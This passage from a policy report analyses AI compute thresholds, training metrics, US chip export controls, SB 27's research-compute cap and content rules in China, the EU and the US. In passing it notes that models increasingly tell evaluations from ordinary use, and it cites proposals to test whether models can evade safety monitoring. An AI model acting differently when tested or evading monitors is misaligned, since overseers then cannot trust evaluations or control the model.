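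Heim and Koessler conclude that it is not obvious whether a threshold should rise or fall over time. They would lower it as efficiency improves and raise it if the models it covers turn out to pose limited risk. They also think the level should depend on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand an attack. The power to amend the threshold is therefore as important as its starting value, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend that policymakers be able to change both the value and the metric.

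The EU can update its threshold more quickly than California can. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, or add other indicators, through a delegated act, a regulation it adopts itself that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act mentions improvements in algorithms and hardware as reasons for such changes. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

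California's choice gives companies more certainty and keeps elected representatives in control of who is covered. But a full legislative session may pass before anyone corrects a threshold that loses its meaning within 15 months. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a guide to carrying out SB 53, still lists which companies to cover among the state's design choices. SB 27, a bill introduced in December 2026, combines a compute threshold of 10^25 with a test of research spending (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the bill would also let the government decide how its limits on AI development change over time.

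Congress could temporarily override the state thresholds. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, though nobody had formally introduced it.

### What the Claude disclosure means for SB 53 and RAISE

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish, its co-founder, disclosed the Claude training figures on December 4, 2026. Most of that year's models, including some frontier models, are below the 10^26 threshold even when reinforcement learning is counted.

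This does not exempt Anthropic from SB 53, because a company becomes a frontier developer by training, or starting to train, a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks the statement is consistent with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Claude Opus 5.5, having used more than that. If any of them did, Anthropic is a frontier developer, and its revenue makes it a large one.

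Most of the duties that follow from this status still apply only to frontier models, as the act defines them.

| Duty in SB 53 | Who owes it | Does it cover a model under 10^26 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No. The framework has to cover only frontier models |
| Publish a transparency report on release | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | No |
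| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | No |
| Protect whistleblowers | All frontier developers | Partly. The act defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models |

California therefore could not penalise a large developer for releasing one of the most capable models in the world without a transparency report, though the company may publish one voluntarily. A competitor that kept every model below 10^26 FLOP would not count as a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue or how capable its models were. RAISE uses the same compute threshold and revenue test, so its model-based duties have the same gap.

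Distillation makes it less certain whether a model meets the threshold. Nesov suggests that Claude Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly on the output of a larger Mythos model. If so, its status might depend on whether the larger model's operations count towards Opus 4.8's total, which SB 53 does not settle.

A drafter could close much of the gap without changing the compute threshold. The threshold could determine which developers are covered, and the duties could then apply to every model that a covered developer considers comparable in ability to its frontier models. Companies that never reach the threshold would still be left out, but a covered company's obligations would no longer depend on how efficiently it trained each model.

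The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times lower, so it probably covers more of these models. It is unclear how many, because Anthropic also stated that many of them used considerably less than 10^26. The disclosure also weakens one argument against the 10^25 threshold. Sacks called it about 100 times too low for leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than ten times the threshold.

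### Compute that a model uses after training

Thresholds on training compute also leave out the operations a model performs when someone uses it. A model can produce a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. Either method can improve performance without adding to the training compute.

A model with 70 billion parameters performs about 1.4 × 10^14 operations to write a 1,000-token answer, by the approximation for generating text. If it makes 100 attempts and reasons for 100,000 tokens in each, it performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations, 10,000 times as many. If each attempt has a 2% chance of finding a working cyberattack and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Repetition helps most when a computer can check the result, as it often can with an attack on software.

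*Beyond Training* gives a hypothetical case in which an ability takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers immediately, but only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with compute during use. The paper draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who identified four ways to build a frontier model while staying below a training threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse components of other models, expand a trained model, or spend more compute during use. A careful rule can cover the first three by counting the compute used for the earlier models, but this doesn't work for the fourth because the extra compute isn't part of training.

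In 2024, Hooker called compute thresholds shortsighted, partly because they leave out improvements made at the time of use, and warned that they might soon be obsolete. A few months later, OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering. Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker's objection that efficiency improvements would probably weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, leaving regulators time to adjust the threshold or add other measures. Other defenders, including Erben and colleagues, proposed procedures for updating the EU threshold but left enforcement during use as an open problem.

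Later events have supported Hooker on both points. Reasoning models became standard, and the Claude disclosure shows frontier models falling below a threshold meant to identify them. The defenders' argument for compute as an initial filter still holds, but only if someone keeps the threshold up to date.

Counting the compute used to run a model toward the threshold would create new problems. The total depends mostly on the model's popularity, so a million students asking for homework help could use more compute than one attacker running a model for a week. A developer also cannot know the total before release. A limit on compute per task would track the risk more closely, but somebody would have to monitor individual tasks, which would reduce users' privacy. *Beyond Training* finds that 15 of 20 possible ways to monitor, verify or restrict models in use already have a basis in commercial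 technology, but none of the 20 is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

### Other ways to measure a model

Capability tests come closest to measuring what a regulator wants to know. To test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, evaluators might have novices carry out a simulated sequence of steps, some with the model and some without, and compare their success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes tests of this kind. They require participants, time and a finished model, so a regulator cannot use them to decide which training runs to watch. The results also depend on how hard the testers try to bring out the model's abilities, and models are increasingly able to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

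A general index of ability is cheaper. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. It measures the finished model, so it reflects gains from reinforcement learning. But the score is uncertain. Epoch AI's *ai capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an uncertainty range from about 151.5 to 158.4. A legal limit of 155 would fall inside that range, so the developer could plausibly argue that the model was below the limit, and the regulator that it was above.

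Effective compute is meant to keep the simplicity of counting operations while accounting for better methods. It multiplies the operations used by the gain in efficiency since a reference date. A model that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with methods six times as efficient as those of the reference year, would have an effective compute of 1.2 × 10^26. Heim and Koessler consider this a better proxy for risk than raw compute but much harder to measure, as the disagreement about efficiency shows. If methods improve threefold a year, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP two years after the reference date would have an effective compute of 9 × 10^25, just below California's threshold. If they improve 60-fold a year, the figure would be 3.6 × 10^28, or 360 times that threshold.

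Pretraining loss has attracted the most attention recently. It is the average of −ln(p) over a test text, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's figures to support the proposal for common limits.

Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects better methods as well as more compute. A researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) preferred loss to compute for this reason, but doubted that loss was exactly the right measure. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. This counts somewhat against the expectation that the link between compute and ability will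 change gradually, although the loss figures alone are not enough to determine how much of the acceleration came from efficiency and how much from larger runs.

Faisal and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) both report the figures below, which support Kaplan's objection that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. The figures compare four OpenAI models using scores from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

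| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. A low loss therefore suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but models with a higher loss may be capable too.

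Kaplan also warns that developers could shift the number through their choice of training set-up and test format, and that a limit on loss might push them towards smaller pretrained models with heavier reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. This last objection is the most serious for a drafter, because the rule would then change how companies build models, possibly for the worse. The same objection applies to any threshold that counts pretraining alone, including the one Heim and Koessler proposed.

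Loss is also difficult to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, with a total loss of 12. If one splits the sentence into 10 tokens and the other into 15, their average losses per token are 1.2 and 0.8. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but only if both companies used the same test text, and OpenAI measures loss on its own private code.

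Pachocki had acknowledged several of these problems, including the lack of a clear link between a given loss and any particular danger. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a limit on loss would still be better than nothing, but they add that a company could game it, for example by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was.

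Kaplan suggests replacing the single limit with a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working in the companies would check the results. These measures would give a regulator a much better picture of models like o3 than a compute count would, but they would arrive later and cost more to obtain.

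SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify. Training compute meets these conditions better than the alternatives. That makes it a sensible first filter, with a threshold low enough to catch likely candidates for the expensive duties and capability tests to decide which models bear them. The department would also need the power to bring models below the threshold under the rules, as the European Commission already can, because no threshold chosen in advance will catch every model that becomes highly capable with little compute.

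## Limiting access to chips and computing power

A compute threshold gives the government information about a large training run but doesn't limit the developer's access to chips. Access controls and compute caps restrict computing power directly.

Governments can control access to advanced AI chips because so few companies make them, whereas training data and algorithms have no such bottleneck. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines used to make the chips.

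Limiting access to chips gives governments more control over training than over use. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the top open models, including China's Kimi, take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Access controls can therefore delay a rival's next model, but they do little to restrict a model that people have already downloaded.

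### Export licences

US export law requires a seller to get a licence for a chip depending on its performance and destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that issues the licences, measures performance as total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Its total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by bit length, is therefore about 15,800. It performs 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same TPP. Export law thus adjusts for precision, unlike the operation counts in the EU AI Act and SB 53.

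| Date | Change in US rules | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips that are fast and also exchange data quickly with other chips | Blocks Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia designs the H800 for China, with slower links |
| October 2023 | Removes the test of link speed | Blocks the H800. The much slower H20 stays legal |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule creates worldwide licensing | The government never enforces it |
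| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 | Sales stop until Washington starts granting licences that summer |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 and similar chips | Some licensed sales to China |
| November 2026 | Licence for chips in foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies | Limits renting as well as buying |

Before 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed applications to export chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China with a presumption of refusal. In January, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed these limits.

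The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order and that shipments of the chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of those to US customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The US government also takes a 25% fee, according to JD Supra.

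These checks show what the chip can do and who says they will use it, but much less about what happens after delivery. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls depend on someone noticing when a buyer resells chips through a third country or lets a banned company use them, and that the controls provide no way to detect either.

The number of chips that reach China depends on officials in both the US and China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, called deliveries negligible in July, although more buyers had US licences by then. China also licenses imports, and in August it approved the first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that each company's US allowance was understood to be up to 100,000 chips,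 most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before halting shipments. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

Licensing can respond to events faster than a statute, but it depends heavily on the judgement of a few officials. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that the bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. Kessler has publicly defended the sales, arguing that they strengthen the American technology industry.

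Congress may take away some of this discretion. House and Senate leaders agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). All three were in the House text by December 8, but Congress had not yet passed the bill (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*).

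### Renting chips and checking customers

For years a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not import. The bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes how the rule of November 19, 2026 narrowed that position.

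*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a new rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, requires a seller to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the sale, its owner or operator needs a licence. Those already serving such a customer have 90 days to get a licence. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social networks use.

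The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the seller reports the transaction.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or at several that operate as a unit, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. Apertus 70B was trained on up to 4,096 chips of about the same speed, more than five times the limit. At 16-bit precision, the limit equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. If the chips achieve a third of that, a customer just under the limit would need about 15 months to perform 10^25 FLOP. The limit therefore makes it impractical to train frontier models at one site but leaves ample computing power to train smaller ones.

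Enforcement depends on data centres knowing who their customers are. The revoked Executive Order 14110 had called for identity checks on foreign customers of US cloud companies. The November rule uses export law to bring back a version of these checks. It requires data centres, chip foundries and exporters to look into who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

A cloud company's billing records already show which chips a customer rented, for how long and how they were connected. A provider could use them to warn a regulator when a customer approaches a set amount of computing, and the same records would help in an emergency. In tests, classifiers using power and network data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has systematically tested them on customers who try to disguise their work. A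 provider also can't see what a customer does on the customer's own chips or with another provider, and it may not know who ultimately owns the customer.

Chip buyers' ownership has already caused disputes. On May 31, 2026, the bureau confirmed that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence for advanced chips wherever its subsidiary is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have bought Blackwell chips abroad without licences for 18 months, and that Trump officials disagreed over whether the rules had a gap. House Democrats are asking for records of an investigation into possible chip diversion through Megaspeed in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

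Outside surveillance cannot do much to fill these gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that satellites can reliably detect a data centre only if it uses at least about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. A site at the November rule's limit is less than a tenth of that size. Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite images for large sites, and found the buildings that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It could trace 15.7 million of the chips to their owners. Ownership records are therefore more useful than satellite images, except for smuggled chips, which may leave no records.

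Barnett also warns that training spread over many small sites could weaken these controls.

### Checks on the chips themselves

The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills in the defence package, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. As drafted, it allows verification through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

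A trusted server can check roughly how far away a chip is by sending it a message that only that chip can answer and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows for at most 150 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres, and no part of mainland China is that close. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is far away, since network congestion could also have caused the delay.

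The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip makers, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. Nvidia, a member of the association, has not confirmed his account. Even if the tracking works perfectly, it shows only where a chip is, so it would not have detected a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, since those chips were where they were supposed to be.

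Checking what a chip is doing is much harder. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record operations, memory access and power, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a more secure proposal, in which 10,000 small security circuits on each chip count down the amount of computation a licence allows. Each circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so all of them would use only about 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion, but nobody has a working prototype. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to 4 years, and it would be another 4 years before enough chips had the circuits.

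A meter that counts operations would also have trouble distinguishing a dangerous training run from a harmless one, or from a weather simulation. It could enforce a limit on compute more reliably than self-reporting does, but it would have all the weaknesses of using compute as a proxy for risk.

### What DeepSeek shows about export controls

Both supporters and critics of export controls cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence. Its December 2024 technical report on the V3 model describes a training run on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips that took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about eight weeks. DeepSeek put the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour and leaving out earlier research and experiments. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by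 the standard approximation, roughly half that of Apertus 70B.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built by training V3 further with reinforcement learning. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests, a few months after OpenAI first showed o1. DeepSeek later reported that this additional training used 512 H800 chips and cost $294,000.

Critics concluded that the controls had failed because a Chinese company had nearly caught up using chips that Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy US rules. The shortage may even have pushed the company's engineers to find more efficient methods, in which case the controls helped to create a stronger competitor.

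Supporters reply that the H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, so V3 is weak evidence about the tighter rule that followed. A company can keep using its chips for years after a ban, so the effect of the 2023 rule would appear only in later models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3's low cost was roughly in line with the normal yearly fall in training costs. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and favours export controls. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the chip embargo, not money, was the company's problem.

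The supporters are right about the dates, but V3 still counts against the 2022 rule. Nvidia got around that rule by slowing the links between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers then worked around the slow links. The H20 left another gap in the controls because it was weak for training but good at running models, which became more valuable once reasoning models started using a lot of compute after training.

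By late 2026 the best open-weight models in the world are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. A moderate shortage of compute would produce roughly that delay. If training becomes six times more efficient each year and every developer has access to the improved methods, a developer with a third of its rivals' compute can match their current models after about 7 months. On this reasoning, export controls can delay a competitor but cannot stop it permanently, and the delay is shorter when efficiency improves faster.

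The delay alone can't show how much the controls contributed to it, because a lot of restricted hardware still reached China. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips did, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Using the ratio of chips to power in *How to Catch a GPU*, that would be about 1.5 million H100-class chips, more than the 1.12 million that Epoch AI could attribute to Chinese owners. The controls may therefore be weak rules that China mostly evaded, or reasonably good rules that the US enforced badly.

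The November rule may provide better evidence, since it limits renting chips as well as buying them. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since then, and suggests that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them overseas. James reports that China's own chip makers are also taking over the domestic market. As their chips improve, US licensing will do less to limit China's access to computing power.

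### Caps on compute for research

Compute caps apply to developers that already have chips. The earlier international proposals would limit the size of a training run, while two proposals from late 2026 would limit how much of its computing power a company uses to make AI more capable.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report how much of its computing power goes to capabilities research. The company logs every job on its chips, recording the chip-hours, the user and, depending on the type of job, the model, code or data involved. It converts usage on different chips to a common unit, and AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by purpose. Any research that could make models more capable counts as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. The company publishes the share of computing power in each category, perhaps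 every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not classify as capabilities research. An outside auditor checks the results.

In one example, a company without a cap uses 66% of its compute for capabilities, including 2% that both serves customers and produces training data. Another 19% only serves customers, and the rest is used for safeguards and other research or sits idle. With a cap, the share for capabilities would fall to 20% and the share for serving customers would rise to 51%. The company could keep all its chips and earn more from them while its research slowed.

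Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method could withstand a company determined to cheat. With stronger auditing, they expect an error of about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company reporting 20% could be using 26%, which is 30% more than the cap allows. The boundary between categories is also a problem, since they admit they have no crisp definition of capabilities research.

California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7, 2026, would make such a cap law. It would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and spent over $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay. From April 2027, the bill would limit the percentage of their compute they could use for that research, but it leaves the figure blank.

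SB 27 would also impose a waiting period, though it doesn't yet specify the length. During this period, which would follow the last change to a frontier model's weights, the developer could not use the model to speed up its own AI research, but could sell access to it, test it and use it for safety work. From July 2027 a state office could impose other limits on the pace of progress or set a minimum amount of compute for safety. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, or a percentage of global revenue if that is higher.

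Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsors, hope it might gain a year or so, though they call that quite optimistic. They object mainly that the cap and the waiting period cover only models above 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with smaller models, and at the current pace of improvement, a new small model may soon outperform the older large models that the company can use after the waiting period. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. They also worry that startups could do the restricted research with a large developer's models and pass the results back to the developer.

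Independent checks of the companies' compute reports would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator would have no power to audit before then. The bill also lets each developer choose how to measure its operations, which favours companies with many kinds of chip because they have more ways to make the research share look small.

Because the cap is a percentage, it also allows more research compute as a company buys more chips. In Dean and Larsen's example, the cap cuts research compute by a factor of 3.3. If the company's total compute doubled every year, its research compute would return to the original amount in about 21 months, with the cap still in force. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this, but the limit would be the same for a company with ten thousand chips as for one with a million.

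Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, supports other parts of SB 27 but has doubts about capping a fraction of compute. Mowshowitz endorses the bill and expects critics to call it regulatory capture, meaning a law that protects the companies it claims to restrain. He replies that the bill's limits would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage because smaller developers would be exempt.

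## Writing and enforcing a content rule

A content rule has to describe the regulated material clearly enough that a developer, a platform and a judge would classify the same examples the same way, whereas a compute rule can start with a numerical threshold. The drafter of a content rule also has to decide whether it applies to a model's training data or its outputs, what test shows compliance, and who has to pass that test.

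### Defining the content

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, has a narrow definition that covers intimate images of an identifiable person published without that person's consent. AI-made images count as "digital forgeries" if a reasonable viewer could not tell them from authentic ones. A moderator can judge most of this from the image, but needs the victim's complaint to learn that there was no consent.

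California's 2024 election-deepfake law, AB 2839, had a much looser definition. It prohibited "materially deceptive" audio and video about elections, including media that showed candidates doing or saying things they had not done or said, a description that also fits satire. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, sued minutes after the governor signed the law. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers, California could not tell the court whether his video broke the law. A drafter can find such problems early by testing the definition on a dozen awkward examples.

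The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) lists 31 risks. Some are fairly specific, such as using a person's likeness without permission or disclosing a trade secret. Others, such as harming the national image, could cover almost any criticism of the government. The provider has to write test questions for each risk and describe how its staff will recognise a bad answer, so the regulated company writes much of the working definition of each risk.

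### China's tests before launch

China's 2023 measures require any generative AI service that could shape public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards, described a 2024 predecessor of the current standard as setting a clear benchmark for that assessment. The current standard took effect on November 1, 2025. The IT firm Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) lists it as recommended, not mandatory, but a provider that ignored it would still have to satisfy the regulator another way. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

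The provider starts by sampling each source of training data, whether a website, supplier or open dataset. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", a phrase that covers 29 of the 31 risks, the provider may not collect from it. The provider samples the data again after collection and applies the same limit. It also records where the data came from. It may not use pages that a robots.txt file closes to crawlers, commercial data without a valid contract, or users' conversations without their authorisation.

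The provider then filters all the data with keywords, classifiers or spot checks by people. It keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 questions that might draw out bad answers, which it updates monthly. The bank must include at least 20 questions for each of the 31 risks, and at least 50 for each of the 17 that concern "socialist core values" or discrimination. The provider also keeps a bank of at least 500 questions the model should refuse and another of at least 500 it should answer.

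The main checks, with the smallest sample the standard allows, are these.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items of each type (text, images, audio, video) | 96% free of prohibited material |
| Training data, with automatic tools | 10% of each type | 98% free of prohibited material |
| Records for data it collected itself | 1,000 items | All have records |
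| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 with automatic tools | 90% safe in both |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |

This standard penalises a model for refusing too much, which few content rules do. The questions that a model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs and history, as well as gender, age and health, so a provider cannot pass by refusing to discuss politics at all. The test does not protect free discussion, because the answers must still avoid the 31 risks, but its design is worth copying. A law on dangerous chemistry, for example, could limit how often a model refuses ordinary homework questions as well as how often it answers dangerous ones.

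The pass marks tolerate a lot of error. A model can give unsafe answers to 100 of 1,000 test questions and still pass. Because the test uses a sample, a model whose true rate of safe answers is 89% would pass about one time in six. The limits on training data leave even more room for error. A training set the size of Apertus's, 15 trillion tokens, could contain about 300 billion tokens of prohibited text and still meet the 98% mark. That may be tolerable for insults, each of which does limited harm. But the limit would not keep out a few thousand papers on how to make a virus more infectious, and the standard has no category for hazardous science anyway.

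After launch, the provider has to monitor what users enter, suspend those who keep entering prohibited material, and repeat the assessment after any important update. Users must be able to stop the provider from training on their conversations, and if the setting is in a menu, it must take no more than four clicks to reach.

Separate rules for labels took effect on September 1, 2025, along with a mandatory technical standard. Providers must put visible labels on synthetic content that could mislead people, and must record in the file's metadata that AI made it and which provider is responsible. Platforms must check the metadata of what users upload. They label a post as AI-generated if the metadata confirms it, as possibly AI-generated if only the user declares it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform only detects signs of it.

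### How China enforces its rules, and what models answer

Most public evidence on enforcement comes from the regulator's own counts. The Cyberspace Administration reported in June 2025 that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 pieces of content. In February 2026 it reported action against more than 13,000 accounts in a drive against unlabelled AI content. These figures show that the regulator is enforcing the rules, but they can't show how well the rules work without an estimate of how much prohibited or unlabelled content remained.

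It is harder to see whether the training-data requirements are enforced. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the Standardization Administration of China's text, doubts that the stricter measures are enforceable when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so quickly. The doubt seems reasonable. Anyone can check a chatbot's answers by asking it questions, but an inspector needs access to a company's data and records to check whether it obtained consent for personal data.

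The effect on answers is easier to measure. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to models from inside and outside China. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused about a third of them, while OpenAI's GPT models and Meta's Llama refused less than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. They censored more even when questioned in English, which suggests that Chinese-language training text is not the whole explanation and that the companies adjusted their models afterwards.

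The models in that study were older than the 2025 standard, so the study does not show what effect the limit on refusals has had. A provider could meet the limit by replacing refusals with approved answers, and a regulator that counts only refusals would miss the change. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as American models did. The center is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls against China.

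### Disclosure, marking and removal in the EU and the US

The EU and California have chosen a lighter control on training data, a public summary. The other duties in the table concern output.

| Rule | What it requires | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU training-data summary | Public summary, following the Commission's template | Developers of general-purpose models, including open ones | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market |
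| EU marking duties | Machine-readable marks on synthetic content, and a notice on deepfakes | The generator's provider for the marks, whoever deploys it for the notice | August 2, 2026, with extra time for marks from older generators |
| California AB 2013 | Public summary on 12 topics | Anyone who builds or substantially modifies a generative system for public use in California | January 1, 2026, for releases since January 2022 |
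| US Take It Down Act | Removal within 48 hours of a valid request | Platforms that host users' content | May 19, 2026, a year after the criminal ban on publishing |

The extra time in the EU comes from amendments to the AI Act. The Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks, and legislators agreed in May 2026 to move the deadline up to December 2, 2026. The Commission has been able to fine developers over the training-data summary since August 2026.

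In the EU template, developers name the large public datasets they used and list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. California's summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size and dates, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether it used synthetic data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces California's full list.

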